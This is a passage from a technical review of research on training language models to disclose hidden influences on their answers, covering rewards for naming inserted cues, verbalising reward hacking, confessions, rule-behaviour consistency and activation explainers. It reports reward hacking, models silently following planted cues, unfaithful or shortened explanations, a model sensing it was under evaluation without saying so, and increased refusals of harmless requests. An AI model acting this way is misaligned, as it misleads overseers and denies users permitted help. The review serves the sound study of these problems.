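The improvements on the test set are large, especially for opinions. Only Qwen's score of 0.691 strongly supports Cheah and colleagues' claim that generalisation to new datasets is consistent. The ability to name influential random words barely carried over. Opinions are probably easier because they follow a few templates and always come at the end of the question, while a random word could be anywhere.

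Transfer between the two kinds of insertion was weak. In Cheah and colleagues' results table, Llama trained on opinions scored 0.178 on random words, compared with 0.048 for untrained Llama. Llama trained on random words scored 0.057 on opinions. Qwen showed no gain on the test set in either direction. In their text, Cheah and colleagues mistakenly describe the 0.178 as the score on opinions after training on random words. They take it as a hint that Llama learned a general rule linking influence to disclosure, but these results are thin evidence for such a rule.

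The researchers also tried supervised training, in which the model learned to answer Yes or No when asked whether an insertion had changed its answer. The correlation between Qwen's answers and the truth rose from 0.239 to 0.552 for random words and from −0.049 to 0.592 for opinions, but stayed below 0.14 on held-out tasks. Several of Llama's scores are identical for the training and test sets, which suggests a reporting error. When these models had to explain an answer, they still gave generic reasons or denied that the word had mattered. Cheah and colleagues conclude that supervised training teaches detection but not disclosure. However, the models may have failed to identify the cause rather than withheld it. The Yes-or-No task specifies the insertion, while a model explaining its answer has to pick it out from the rest of the question.

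Cheah and colleagues checked for two easy ways to earn the reward. A model could write less, to avoid mentioning an irrelevant word by accident, or copy much of the question, to be sure of including the right one. Copying didn't increase noticeably in the explanations that correctly mentioned an insertion. But explanations got shorter, particularly those that mentioned no insertion, which the researchers describe as a risk-averse strategy. Shorter explanations may leave out context that a reader needs.

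Another problem is that the influence labels come from the model before training. If training changes which opinions the model follows, the reward still reflects its old behaviour. Part of the gain could come from decisions drifting towards the old labels, a version of the ambiguity that Pres and colleagues described. Cheah and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but did not measure the drift or check whether the models became less accurate.

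### What a matched word can establish

The program that checks for mentions looks for the inserted word or another form of it. In one example, Qwen must decide whether a scene with two window cleaners shows "several educated people". Inserting "educated" changed its answer from Yes to No. Before training, Qwen explained that nothing in the scene supported the inference that the people were "educated", which counted as a mention. After training on random words, it explained that the scene gave no information about their "education level", which didn't count. Qwen made the same point in both explanations and didn't say in either that the word had changed its answer.

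The opinion examples are more worrying. Qwen had to decide whether a cyclist riding down the road was fixing his bike. It answered "No" on its own, but switched to "Maybe" (option C) when the user's colleague suggested it. The trained model's explanation argued for "Maybe" on the evidence and then added, "The colleague's answer of C is correct." The explanation earned the full reward, although a reader would think the model had worked out the answer itself and merely agreed with the colleague.

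A model could learn to name what changed its answer without detecting any influence. The suggested option is always wrong, so when the model's answer matches it, the suggestion is often the reason. A model that mentioned the colleague whenever it agreed with them would therefore often be rewarded. The trained models may have learned more than this rule. In another example, the trained Qwen agreed with a suggestion from the user's family that had not changed its answer, and it correctly did not mention the family. Comparing the trained models with the rule would show how much more they had learned.

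It is also hard to interpret cases where the model doesn't mention a hint. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* gives examples in which a hint changes the content of the reasoning without appearing in it. In one, the model skips options it considered when there was no hint and goes to the hinted answer. Word matching can't detect such effects.

A language model can apply a stricter standard than a word match. Fu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Be Monitored*, use one as a judge to train chains of thought with GRPO. Their cues include suggested answers, extra evidence, and pressure to deceive or to answer wrongly on purpose. The judge sees the final answer and the reasoning in separate calls. It decides whether the answer is the one the cue encourages, and whether the reasoning credits the cue and commits to that answer:

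| | Reasoning credits the cue | Reasoning doesn't |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Answer follows the cue | +4 | −2 |
| Answer doesn't | −2 | 0 |

Cheah's reward treats the two kinds of agreement equally. This reward is 4 when the model openly follows a cue and 0 when it ignores the cue, and training changes the model's answers as well as its reasoning. The model therefore has an incentive to follow cues, including those that encourage deception.

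Reinforcement learning raised Fu and colleagues' main score for all three models they trained, no matter which of three other models did the monitoring. The gains ranged from 0.75 to 30.5 points on a 100-point scale. Mistral Small had the largest gain, rising from 45.8 to 76.3.

Fu and colleagues also show that even a perfect judge of mentions may not reveal how often a monitor catches the answers that a cue caused. The difficulty is that a model's answers vary by chance. Suppose a model picks B 50% of the time with the professor's sentence and 20% of the time without it. At least 60% of the B answers given with the sentence then depend on it. Suppose also that the reasoning credits the professor in 60% of those B answers. These could be exactly the answers the professor caused, in which case the monitor catches all of them. Or they could include every B answer that the model would have given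 anyway, in which case it catches only a third. In general, with R for the minimum share of cued answers that depend on the cue and m for the share that credit it:

(m + R − 1) / R ≤ share of caused answers caught ≤ m / R

with both limits kept between 0 and 1. Collecting more samples makes m and R more precise but doesn't close the gap. Fu and colleagues are accordingly careful to say that higher scores don't establish better faithfulness.

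Cheah and colleagues avoid this problem by always taking the model's most probable answer, which makes each comparison repeatable. But if two answers are almost equally probable, nearly any inserted word might change which one the model gives. Naming that word would then be accurate but tell the user little about why the model gave its answer.

### Teaching admissions before reinforcement learning

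All these rewards require someone to know the cue during reinforcement learning. Developers usually don't know the flaws in their own rewards, or they would fix them. *Reward hacking* is exploiting such flaws to score well without doing the intended task. *Teaching Models to Verbalize Reward Hacking in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Turpin, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) tries to get a model to disclose reward hacking by fine-tuning it on different cues before reinforcement learning. Hase and Potts later compared this method, verbalisation fine-tuning (VFT), with CST.

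VFT starts with questions on which a cue changes the model's answer but the reasoning doesn't say so. Another model, Claude 4 Sonnet, lightly edits the reasoning that the model wrote without the cue, so that it credits the cue and ends with the cued answer. For a law question about a state's boycott of companies that trade with Cuba, the original reasoning chose C. The edited version keeps most of the analysis, notes that an earlier response pointed to B, and chooses B. Turpin and colleagues start from the uncued reasoning because a cue often distorts what the model writes. As in CST's rewrites, the admission is constructed. The training data also includes questions on which the cue had no effect, with ordinary reasoning.

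The experiment used Llama 3.1 8B and seven cues. VFT covered two of them: a black square next to an option, and a wrong answer presented as the model's own before it was asked to reason. Reinforcement learning then used a deliberately flawed reward. On 90% of questions, a cue pointed to a wrong option, and the model was rewarded for choosing it. The rest had no cue, and the model was rewarded for the correct answer. This stage did not reward the model for mentioning a cue.

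Turpin and colleagues compared VFT against *consistency training*, which teaches a model to ignore cues, and against no preparation. The table gives averages for the five cues that VFT didn't cover. The naming rates are shares of the answers that a cue influenced, and the silent-following rates are shares of all answers.

| Preparation | Names the cue, before RL | Names the cue, after RL | Follows it silently, before RL | Follows it silently, after RL |
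| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 8% | 11% | 9% | 88% |
| Consistency training | 4% | 1% | 2.5% | 99% |
| VFT | 43% | 94% | 6% | 6% |

Consistency training looks safest before reinforcement learning but is worst after it. Under the flawed reward, every model learned to follow the cues at least 99% of the time, so the earlier resistance didn't last. The habit of naming cues persisted and even grew, probably because a model can admit to a cue while following it, so reinforcing the cued answers also reinforced the admissions that came with them. This strong result didn't require a grader that reads the reasoning during reinforcement learning. In another run, three of the cues were also left out of reinforcement learning. The VFT model followed those cues without naming them 15% of the time, compared with 63% for the unprepared model.

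However, the admissions became less informative. Before reinforcement learning, when a new cue had no effect, the VFT model correctly avoided naming it 97% of the time. Its *balanced accuracy*, the average of that figure and the rate at which it named real influences, rose from 68% to a peak of 77% during reinforcement learning, then fell to 57% as the model began to name cues almost every time. If it was naming about 94% of real influences by then, it was also naming the cue in roughly 80% of cases where the cue had made no difference. Phi-CCT would penalise this, but the flawed reward did not, because following the cue nearly always earned the reward.

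The model's admissions also got vaguer. Early on, it often gave both the cued answer and the one the evidence supported, but later it mostly just mentioned a hint. It also sometimes claimed to be biased on questions that had no cue. Turpin and colleagues can't tell whether these claims are hallucinations or reports of real biases.

They also warn that the new cues were fairly similar to the training cues, and that encouraging a model to discuss exploits might help it find complicated ones. *Reward Description Training*, from *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026), compares outputs and their scores across training to infer a description of what the reward favours, without using planted cues. A good description should raise the score of a model that hasn't yet learned the rewarded behaviour. The model then learns to state the description in its reasoning.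 Training on causes found in ordinary use may also help, since *Would this change your answer?* (2026) reports that the effects of such training carried over to professor cues.

### Rewarding confessions separately

Admissions are harder to encourage when another reward penalises the behaviour they reveal. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a way to separate the two rewards. After answering, the model receives a system message requesting a second output, the *confession*, in which it lists the instructions the answer should have followed, assesses whether it followed each one, and notes any uncertainties. A separate reward model scores the confession for honesty, and that score never affects the reward for the answer. A model that cheats and admits it therefore keeps any reward it got by cheating and receives a further reward for the admission.

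OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking this way. In one example, a user wanted a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model wrote "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence, although its chain of thought shows that it was only approximating the counts. In the confession, it reported that it had not met the requirement.

In tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model broke its instructions without confessing in 4.4% of cases on average. As OpenAI defines it, this figure depends on how often the model misbehaves, as does Turpin and colleagues' rate of silent cue-following. The model would have failed to confess 11% of its violations if it broke instructions in 40% of responses, but 44% if it broke them in only 10%.

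OpenAI also trained a model using a weak, easily fooled judge to score both its answers and its confessions. The model learned to exploit the judge in its answers, which got worse according to a stronger evaluator. But its confessions became more accurate, and it eventually admitted to nearly all its violations. OpenAI explains that telling the truth, with evidence, is usually easier than inventing a coherent story that fools the judge.

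That explanation is plausible for miscounted words, because the judge can find the evidence in the answer. It is less convincing for hidden influences. If the model chose B because of the professor, the response may contain no sign of it, and the judge doesn't test for it by removing the professor's sentence and asking again. OpenAI reports that nearly all missed confessions came from real confusion, for example when the model didn't realise it had made a mistake. Similarly, a model that can't detect the professor's influence could honestly report that it had tried to pick the correct option, and the reward model would have no evidence for lowering its score.

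## Rewarding agreement between stated rules and behaviour

A confession, or a mention of the professor, covers a single answer, but users and auditors often want more general information, such as which kinds of request a model will refuse. Models readily state such rules but don't reliably follow them. In an example from Pres and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct says it won't respond to requests that invoke stereotypes or discrimination, then complies when a user asks it to argue that non-Western thinkers should be ignored.

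Mittal (2026), in *Do LLMs Follow Their Own Rules?*, asked four models for their policies on 45 kinds of harmful request and then tested whether their responses matched. Llama-3.3-70B's stated policy was to refuse without exception in 36 of the 45 categories, but on average only about 25% of its responses matched its rules. OpenAI's o4-mini reached 80%, though it gave no testable rule for 13 categories. Most of the test requests were reworded harmful prompts, which models refuse much less often than the originals (23% versus 67% for GPT-4.1). The scores therefore partly reflect how models handle unusual wording.

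Self-CTRL, short for Self-Consistency Training with Reinforcement Learning, rewards a model when its stated rule and its behaviour agree. The model states the rule in one conversation and responds to a request in another. It can't see the rule when it responds, or the response when it states the rule.

### Changing the rule or the response

Write m for the question about the model's rule, e for the rule it states, x for a request and y for its response. A score φ(e, y) is high when the rule fits the response. The average score is

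J = Σ p(e | m) × p(y | x) × φ(e, y)

summed over all possible rules and responses. The two probabilities multiply because the model writes e and y separately. The policy gradient uses the logarithm of this product, which is a sum, so it splits into two parts:

∇J = average of φ(e, y) × ∇ log p(e | m) + average of φ(e, y) × ∇ log p(y | x)

The first part makes well-fitting rules more probable, and the second does the same for well-fitting responses. Self-CTRL gives the first part a weight of 1 − λ and the second a weight of λ. Setting λ to 0 trains only the rule, which Pres and colleagues call *explanation training*. Setting λ to 1 trains only the response, which they call *behaviour training*. They also tried mixed training, with λ = 0.5.

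Suppose a model says 90% of the time that it refuses a certain request, but actually refuses it 20% of the time. If φ is 1 for a match and 0 otherwise, the average score is 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.26. Explanation training would teach the model to say that it complies, raising the score to 0.8, while behaviour training would teach it to refuse, raising the score to 0.9. If both explanations and behaviour can change, the model can reach a perfect score by always refusing and saying so or by always complying and saying so. Which one it reaches depends on the starting point and on λ. If training adjusted the two probabilities directly, this model would end up refusing when λ is above 0.36 and complying when it is below.

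Self-CTRL samples a group of rules and scores each against a reference response, the model's most probable one. It scores a group of responses against a reference rule in the same way, then computes advantages as GRPO does. Because the references come from the current model, Self-CTRL avoids a problem with Cheah and colleagues' method, where the labels describe the model before training. *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) reports the same problem in four models fine-tuned on records of their own behaviour. The models got better at narrow predictions about themselves, but the training also changed their behaviour, so they partly described how they used to behave.

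The same network writes both the rules and the responses, so setting λ to 0 or 1 to train only one of them can still change the other. Pres and colleagues therefore saved samples of the one that was supposed to stay fixed and penalised the model if those samples became less probable.

### Reporting the bias of a coin

Their first experiment uses coins, because a stated probability has an exact score. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct learned to imitate 100 named coins, each with its own chance of heads between 0.1 and 0.9. When asked to flip a coin, it writes 100 letters, each H or T. When asked to describe the coin, it writes a short Python function that contains the probability of heads. If the model's flips contain h heads and t tails, a stated probability p earns

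φ = [h × log p + t × log(1 − p)] / (h + t)

This is the average log-probability of the flips if the stated bias p were correct. For 70 heads and 30 tails, the total before dividing by 100 is about −61.1 for a stated bias of 0.7, −69.3 for 0.5 and −76.5 for 0.9. The reward is highest when h/p = t/(1 − p), which gives p = h/(h + t), the share of heads. A model that produces heads 70% of the time will often give 65 or 75 heads in a batch of 100, but over many batches, stating 0.7 earns the highest average reward.

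In the first stage of training, the model saw flips from all 100 coins and the correct program for 50 of them. Pres and colleagues then applied explanation training to 40 of the remaining coins and kept the last 10 for testing. They measured accuracy with R², which is 1 minus the ratio of the reports' squared error to the squared error of guessing the average bias for every coin. Perfect reports score 1, and a negative score means the reports were less accurate than guessing the average.

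| Coins | R² before | R² after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 40 used in explanation training | −0.23 | 0.65 |
| 10 held out | 0.24 | 0.64 |

These scores compare the reports with the model's own flips. The held-out result matters most because the model was never rewarded for describing those coins. It also matches the 0.62 of a comparison model that was given the correct programs for all 90 other coins. When scored against the coins' true biases, the comparison model did slightly better on the held-out coins (0.69 against 0.63). An earlier study, *Connecting the Dots* (2024), asked models easier questions, such as which of four coins to use to get heads. According to Pres and colleagues, models in such studies could draw qualitative conclusions about coins but struggled to state the exact bias.

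The reports are still imprecise. For ten coins spaced evenly from 0.1 to 0.9, an R² of 0.64 means a typical error of about 0.15, so the model might describe a coin that lands on heads 70% of the time as 55% or 85%. Ten coins is also a small sample. Before explanation training, the model had learned about the two groups in the table in the same way, yet their scores differed by 0.47. Some of the improvement may come from better scaling, since R² penalises a model that ranks the coins correctly but reports biases that are too extreme.

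### Reporting when the model refuses

There is no such formula for how well a rule in ordinary language predicts a response. For their second experiment, Pres and colleagues took requests from SpecEval, a dataset for testing whether models follow principles such as protecting personal information. They grouped 46 principles into ten categories. For each category, the model had to state what it will and won't generate, and under what conditions.

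Eight copies of the untrained Llama, each given different instructions, act as jurors and judge whether the response follows the rule. Four each favour one of utilitarianism, deontology, virtue ethics and care ethics, and the other four each reject one of these views. The reward is the average probability the jurors give to "Yes". The idea is that jurors with opposing values will agree on whether a response follows a precise rule but disagree when the rule is vague.

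Training used 756 requests from eight categories. The tests used new requests under familiar principles, two categories absent from training (hate speech and vulnerable audiences), and two new principles within familiar categories. The jury's scores rose on all of them. Pres and colleagues also trained two baselines with a judge that saw only the rule or only the response and assessed whether it matched how the judge itself would act. On validation requests, the jury gave these baselines 0.42 and 0.61, compared with 0.84 for explanation training and 0.77 for behaviour training. Comparing the rule with the response therefore seems to matter, although Self-CTRL was trained on this score and the baselines weren't.

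Tests with an outside model are more informative. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote 400 borderline requests and predicted whether the trained model would refuse each one, with and without seeing the model's rule. The normalised simulatability gain measures how much seeing the rule improved these predictions. In a separate test, Gemini read a rule and wrote requests that the model should refuse or accept under that rule. The table also shows how often the model complied with harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard safety test, and how often it refused harmless requests from real users.

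| | Before | Explanation training | Mixed | Behaviour training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Simulatability gain | −0.09 | 0.81 | 0.66 | −0.29 |
| Refused when its rule said it would | 36% | 92% | 91% | 62% |
| HarmBench failures | 15% | Smaller drop than with behaviour training | 3.5% | 0.5% |
| Refused harmless requests | 1% or 3% | 3% | 7% | 10% |

The paper gives two inconsistent starting refusal rates for harmless requests, which is why there are two figures. Pres and colleagues describe the increase under behaviour training as small, but many users would notice a model that refuses one harmless request in ten. Accuracy on MMLU stayed within about two percentage points of the original 62%.

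Behaviour training has a negative gain partly because the model became easier to predict without its rule. Gemini's accuracy without the rule rose from 73.0% to 78.5%, while the gains in the table imply that its accuracy with the rule barely changed, from about 71% to 72%. Pres and colleagues explain that the untrained rules were vague, so training the model to satisfy them pushed it towards generic good behaviour that an outsider would expect anyway.

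### What the trained rules look like

Explanation training produced strange rules, though it appears to be a large success. In one example, a user asks for a company policy that gives the AI assistant final control over which projects to prioritise. Before training, the model's rule for requests about AI identity and control was not to make explicit statements about its inner workings or biases. After training, its rule for the same category was not to give instructions for hacking credit card systems, describe suicide methods in detail, or explain how to physically harm someone. The model wrote the policy both times. All eight jurors rejected the first pairing of rule and response and accepted the second.

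The new rule is probably true, but it contains almost no information about AI control. The jurors had instructions to answer "No" if a rule was irrelevant to the request, but the trained rule begins by naming the category, which may have been enough to make it seem relevant. In the examples for other categories, the rules also forbid only a few severe harms.

This affects how to interpret the rise from 36% to 92%, because Gemini writes its test requests from the rule, so a rule that forbids only extreme requests leads to an easier test. Under one trained rule, the model won't explain how to create a deadly pandemic, and Gemini tested this by asking how to engineer a highly lethal virus. Most safety-trained models would refuse that request, with or without Self-CTRL. Pres and colleagues also chose their training settings using a subset of this test, and ran each experiment with one random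 seed.

The simulatability gain is better evidence, because Gemini wrote those 400 requests without seeing the rules. A gain of 0.81 implies that reading the rule raised Gemini's accuracy from 73% to about 95%. But much of this improvement could come from the general fact that the model complies with nearly everything short of serious crimes. That fact is useful to an auditor, and the untrained model's rules obscured it, but it is less than the category-by-category account the model was prompted to give. Giving Gemini the same general sentence for every category would show how much the separate rules add.

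Another useful control would be to give Gemini a different model's rules. Blandfort and Pawar asked twelve models to predict their own behaviour in nine evaluations. Even when the models saw the exact test questions, their predictions correlated with their behaviour at only 0.24. When they were asked about capable AI agents in general, the correlation was 0.28. Blandfort and Pawar conclude that models mostly describe AI assistants in general, with a bias in their own favour. Self-CTRL could correct this because its reward uses the model's own responses, but Pres and colleagues didn't test whether a trained model's rules fit that model better than they fit others.

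### Rules that are consistent but useless

Pres and colleagues found that models often drifted towards the same principle, "be safe", for every category. A model can follow this principle using its own understanding of safety, but people can't use it to predict which requests the model will refuse. The ten separate categories, the requirement for concrete criteria and the jury of opposing views are all attempts to prevent this.

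The coin experiment doesn't have this problem, because a noncommittal report of 0.5 lowers the model's reward whenever the coin is clearly biased. Pres and colleagues wanted the jury to work the same way, with each juror estimating how probable a response was under the rule. But the estimates varied too little to train on, and the jurors tended to judge whether a response was good instead of applying the rule. The researchers settled for asking jurors whether the response complies with the rule, which they consider their biggest limitation. A rule that forbids very little is easy to comply with, so one would expect this reward to produce narrow rules like those about credit card hacking and suicide. These rules aren't vague, but they are uninformative because they cover so little.

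A model could also make its stated rule and behaviour agree by saying it refuses everything and then doing so. To prevent this, Pres and colleagues used a second judge whenever they trained behaviour. It rewards engaging with the request but accepts a refusal if the stated rule calls for one. In mixed training, a model whose rule was to refuse everything could therefore still satisfy both judges. Pres and colleagues also kept training the model on ordinary instructions, which gives it practice at answering and probably does more to prevent blanket refusals.

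A third problem arises when the training data shows too little variation in the model's behaviour. When Pres and colleagues applied Self-CTRL to Qwen3-8B, the model complied with nearly all the training requests, and the jurors were almost unanimous from the start. If a model never refuses, "I won't help with anything harmful" and "I won't explain how to make explosives" can be equally consistent with its behaviour, so the reward can't teach it which requests it would refuse. Explanation training improved Qwen's simulatability only slightly, and its rules still predicted refusals poorly. *Introspective Coupling* (2026) reports a similar failure in training a model to explain how system prompts affect refusals. Prompts such as one for a children's homework programme rarely caused refusals, so the explainer never learned to predict them.

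More borderline requests would probably help, but Pres and colleagues left this for future work. They also didn't test whether the rules stay accurate on inputs designed to defeat them. HarmBench tests whether the model resists harmful requests, but not whether its rule predicts when it will comply. The reward can also miss rare behaviour that would matter a great deal to an auditor, because it only reflects responses sampled during training. Explanation training compares each rule with the model's most probable response, so if a model helps with a dangerous request once in 200 attempts, a rule that it always refuses could still earn full reward.

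### When behaviour should change to fit the rule

Behaviour training alone is hard to count as learning to explain. A model that claims to ignore professors, and is then trained to do so, would be no better at noticing what influences it, and its next untrained claim could be just as wrong. The simulatability results fit this view. In Gemini's second test, behaviour training was even slightly worse than its baseline at making responses match the rules, although the baseline's judge never saw a rule. The stated rule may therefore add little to ordinary training on a model's own judgements.

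*Position* (Pres, Li and colleagues, 2026), an earlier paper from the same group, draws a similar distinction. It uses *self-description* for changing what a model says to fit what it does, and *self-alignment* for the reverse. Self-alignment makes sense when the developer wants the model to follow the stated rule. In one example, a user asked Llama to read applicants' personal statements and flag minority candidates who might struggle with a university's traditional values. Llama's rule prohibited discriminatory content, but Llama offered to do the analysis. Changing the response is clearly better here than weakening the rule until it permits the request. Explanation training did weaken the rule, though this at least gives a developer an accurate warning that the behaviour needs fixing.

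Behaviour training is unsuitable for an auditor who wants to know how an existing model behaves, because it changes that behaviour. It is also risky when the rule is bad. A model that says it defers to experts, but does so only sometimes, could learn to defer every time. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) found a similar problem in models deliberately trained to misbehave. Several kinds of consistency training reduced reward hacking but increased sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users. The paper recommends correcting sycophancy first, then testing the model again. With Self-CTRL, a developer could start with explanation training, read the resulting rules, and use behaviour training only for rules worth keeping.

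## Training models to report causes and internal computations

Self-CTRL's jurors could approve a rule that was true but told them almost nothing. Experiments on the model are a stricter test. Researchers can delete the professor's sentence or alter numbers inside the network, record how the output changes, if at all, and then train an explainer to state the result. Much of this training is supervised, so the explainer imitates correct answers instead of earning rewards for its own attempts, but two of the methods below also use reinforcement learning.

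### Learning the results of experiments

Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, trained explainers to answer three kinds of question about a target model. An automated procedure first finds the answer to each question, and the explainer then minimises

loss = −average of log p(measured answer | question)

The target itself stays fixed. A model that "explains itself" in these experiments is therefore a copy of the target that training has changed.

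Some of the questions are about what a *feature* represents. At each layer, a language model turns every token into a long list of numbers, called an *activation*. A feature is a direction in the space of these lists, and its activity on a token is the dot product of the activation and that direction. If a feature is most active on "Tokyo", "NYC" and "Paris", a good description would be "city names". Another language model reads the description and predicts how active the feature will be on each token. The description's score is how closely these predictions correlate with the real activity. During training, the explainer receives the feature's direction in a slot where a word would normally go, and learns to write the description.

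Other questions are about *activation patching*, which tests whether an internal step matters. The target completes "Paris is the capital of". The researchers then replace its activations for one token, over a block of layers, with the ones it produces for "Rome is the capital of". The explainer must predict whether the answer will change and, if so, to what.

The remaining questions are closest to the professor example. The target sees an exam question that ends with a hint such as "Hint: B", and the explainer predicts whether removing the hint would change the answer, and to what. Removing it changes the answer in about half the examples, as in Cheah and colleagues' data.

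### Self-explanation compared with explanation by other models

The target model for the feature questions was Llama-3.1-8B. A language model scored how well each description matched a reference description, from 0 to 100. The other two columns give the correlation between predicted and real activity, multiplied by 100, first for features left out of training and then for whole activations, which the explainers never saw in training.

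| Explainer | Match with reference | Activity, new features | Activity, whole activations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1-8B (the target) | 76.2 | 45.1 | 49.7 |
| Llama-3-8B | 77.0 | 44.6 | 49.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 77.1 | 42.7 | 46.9 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, prepared translation | 74.1 | 45.2 | 33.8 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, random translation | 63.9 | 39.5 | 12.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 70.3 | 40.6 | 21.1 |
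| Description of the nearest training feature | 58.5 | 33.7 | 38.9 |
| Untrained Llama-3.1-8B, best of five attempts | 40.1 | 36.4 | 43.3 |

Training works well enough that the explainer's descriptions predicted activity slightly better than the reference descriptions did (45.1 against 43.3). Li and colleagues attribute the difference to errors in the references.

They also conclude that a model has *privileged access*, meaning that it can learn to explain itself better than other models can learn to explain it. The table supports a narrower conclusion, because Llama-3-8B is a different model from the target and did just as well. An explainer's success seems to depend on how closely its activations resemble the target's, as Li and colleagues point out. Qwen and the 70B Llama needed an extra layer to translate the target's features into lists of numbers of the right length. Training that layer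 on ordinary text beforehand nearly tripled the 70B model's score on whole activations. Qwen's layer started from random numbers, so Qwen may have done badly partly because it had to learn the translation as well as the task.

A model that can already read the features needs much less data, which is useful because labelling features is expensive. With 1,024 features per layer, or 0.8% of the training set, Llama reached 71% of its final match with the references, and Qwen reached 35%.

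For the other questions, the target was Qwen3-8B. The table shows how often the explainer got the whole answer right.

| Explainer | Activation patching | Removing a hint |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 64.0% | 83.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained | 54.1% | 58.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 5.0% | 8.9% |

The 25-point gap on hints is the best evidence here for privileged access, because both explainers read the same text and neither had to translate an activation. But Qwen may not need to detect the hint's influence. A copy of Qwen can find what Qwen would answer without the hint simply by answering the question, whereas Llama has to predict Qwen's answer, including its mistakes. Having that answer makes it much easier to tell whether the hint changed anything. The experiment therefore shows that sharing the target's knowledge helps, but not whether the explainer can observe what caused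 an answer.

### Descriptions that must reproduce an activation

Li and colleagues' method needs an answer for every training question. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, found a way to train without labels. Their system, from Anthropic, has two parts. A *verbaliser* receives an activation and writes a few short paragraphs about it. A *reconstructor* reads only those paragraphs and tries to reproduce the activation. Writing h for the original activation and ĥ for the reconstruction,

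reward = −‖h − ĥ‖²

which is minus the squared distance between the two. The reconstructor is the listener, and its error is the verbaliser's score.

Training repeats the following steps:

1. Take an activation from a middle-to-late layer of the target model as it reads some text.
2. Have the verbaliser write several descriptions of it.
3. Have the reconstructor turn each description back into an activation.
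4. Use reinforcement learning to make the descriptions with smaller errors more likely. The versions for openly available models use GRPO.
5. Train the reconstructor on the same descriptions by ordinary regression, with the original activation as the correct answer.

Both parts start as copies of the target, but a plain copy has never received an activation in place of a word and writes nonsense. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore begin with supervised training on summaries, written by Claude Opus 4.5, of the text leading up to each activation. They measure progress by

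variance explained = 1 − (reconstruction error / error from always guessing the average activation)

The summaries alone bring this to about 0.3–0.4, and reinforcement learning raises it to 0.6–0.8.

The verbaliser and reconstructor train together, so they could develop a private code, as Treviso and Martins feared for their explainer and listener. The reward doesn't require the text to be readable or even related to the activation's content. To prevent a code from developing, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues use the summaries as a starting point and penalise drift away from it. They also tested for a code by altering the finished text. Paraphrasing it, shuffling its points or translating it into French lowered the variance explained only slightly, and this drop did not grow during training. A code based on exact wording or order would not survive those changes. Compressing the text to two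 or three sentences lowered the variance explained much more, but compression also removes ordinary content.

The descriptions can help researchers find faulty training data. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. Descriptions of its activations repeatedly mentioned Russian well before the answer began, which suggested that the model was treating the user as a Russian speaker. This led the researchers to training examples in which someone had translated the prompts into English but left the responses in the original language.

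In another case, Opus 4.6 had to complete a couplet whose first line ends "had to grab it". The description of its activation at the end of that line mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description, edited related words to match, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the outputs to the model's activation. About half the time, the model then wrote a line that fitted the mouse. This intervention gives fairly good evidence, beyond the description alone, that the model was planning the rhyme.

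### Why the text can be false

A reconstructor can reproduce an activation well from a description that makes false claims. For example, one description of an activation from a passage about Korean historical records named a chronicle, the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, that the passage never mentioned. The chronicle's name still indicates that the text is about Korean court history, which probably helps the reconstructor produce an activation close to the original.

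The researchers tested this by deleting claims one at a time. Deleting true claims damaged the reconstruction more than deleting false ones, so the reward favours true claims to some extent. However, deleting a false claim related to the passage did more damage than deleting an unrelated one, so a related falsehood can help earn the reward. Both patterns were noisy, and the reconstructor is an unreliable test of whether any single claim is true.

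Reconstruction kept improving during training, but the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat and the writing got worse. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues advise readers to trust broad themes more than details, and to trust claims that recur across neighbouring tokens.

These checks cover only claims about the input, which a reader can compare with the original text. The main use of the method is to find things the model doesn't mention, such as a suspicion that it is being tested, and there is no text to compare these with. In one safety test, Opus 4.6 had the chance to blackmail an engineer and declined without saying that the situation looked artificial, but descriptions of its activations called the situation a constructed scenario. Across many tests, the descriptions mentioned evaluation more often for test transcripts than for ordinary use, and less often when the researchers made the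 tests more realistic. This pattern is evidence that the descriptions are informative on average, but an individual description could still be wrong.

### Finding causes by editing prompts

Even a true description of an activation may not explain the output, because a model can represent something without acting on it. *Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits* (CHIVE) looks for causes by experiment. Karvonen and colleagues, who developed it in *Would this change your answer?*, wanted to study behaviour whose cause nobody had planted. CHIVE has four steps:

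1. *Sample.* Run the target model on tens of thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations, with 30 responses to each.
2. *Screen.* Have an investigator model, usually Claude Opus 4.6, flag unexpected behaviour and write a yes-or-no question that detects it.
3. *Investigate.* Have an agent edit the prompt in 5 to 15 ways, collect new responses to each version, and measure how often the behaviour occurs.
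4. *Verify.* Have a judge score how well the experiments support the proposed explanation.

In one case, the model Gemma-3-27B had to explain some code that contained a function called randomNum, with parameters named "max" and "min". The function multiplies a random number between 0 and 1 by "max", rounds down, and adds "min". The call randomNum(10, 2) therefore returns a number from 2 to 11, but Gemma usually said 2 to 9. The investigator tried several edits:

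| Prompt | Responses with the error |
| --- | --- |
| Original, with "max" and "min" | 87% |
| Parameters renamed "a" and "b" | 3% |
| Only "max" renamed, to "a" | 17% |
| Only "min" renamed, to "offset" | 7% |
| Parameters renamed "upper" and "lower" | 57% |
| Comment added to explain what the parameters do | 73% |
| Function shown without the surrounding code | 93% |

The names misled Gemma, mostly when both suggested the limits of a range. The experiments also ruled out the surrounding code as the cause. An investigator that had tried only the first renaming would have found a correct explanation but missed the combined effect of the two names.

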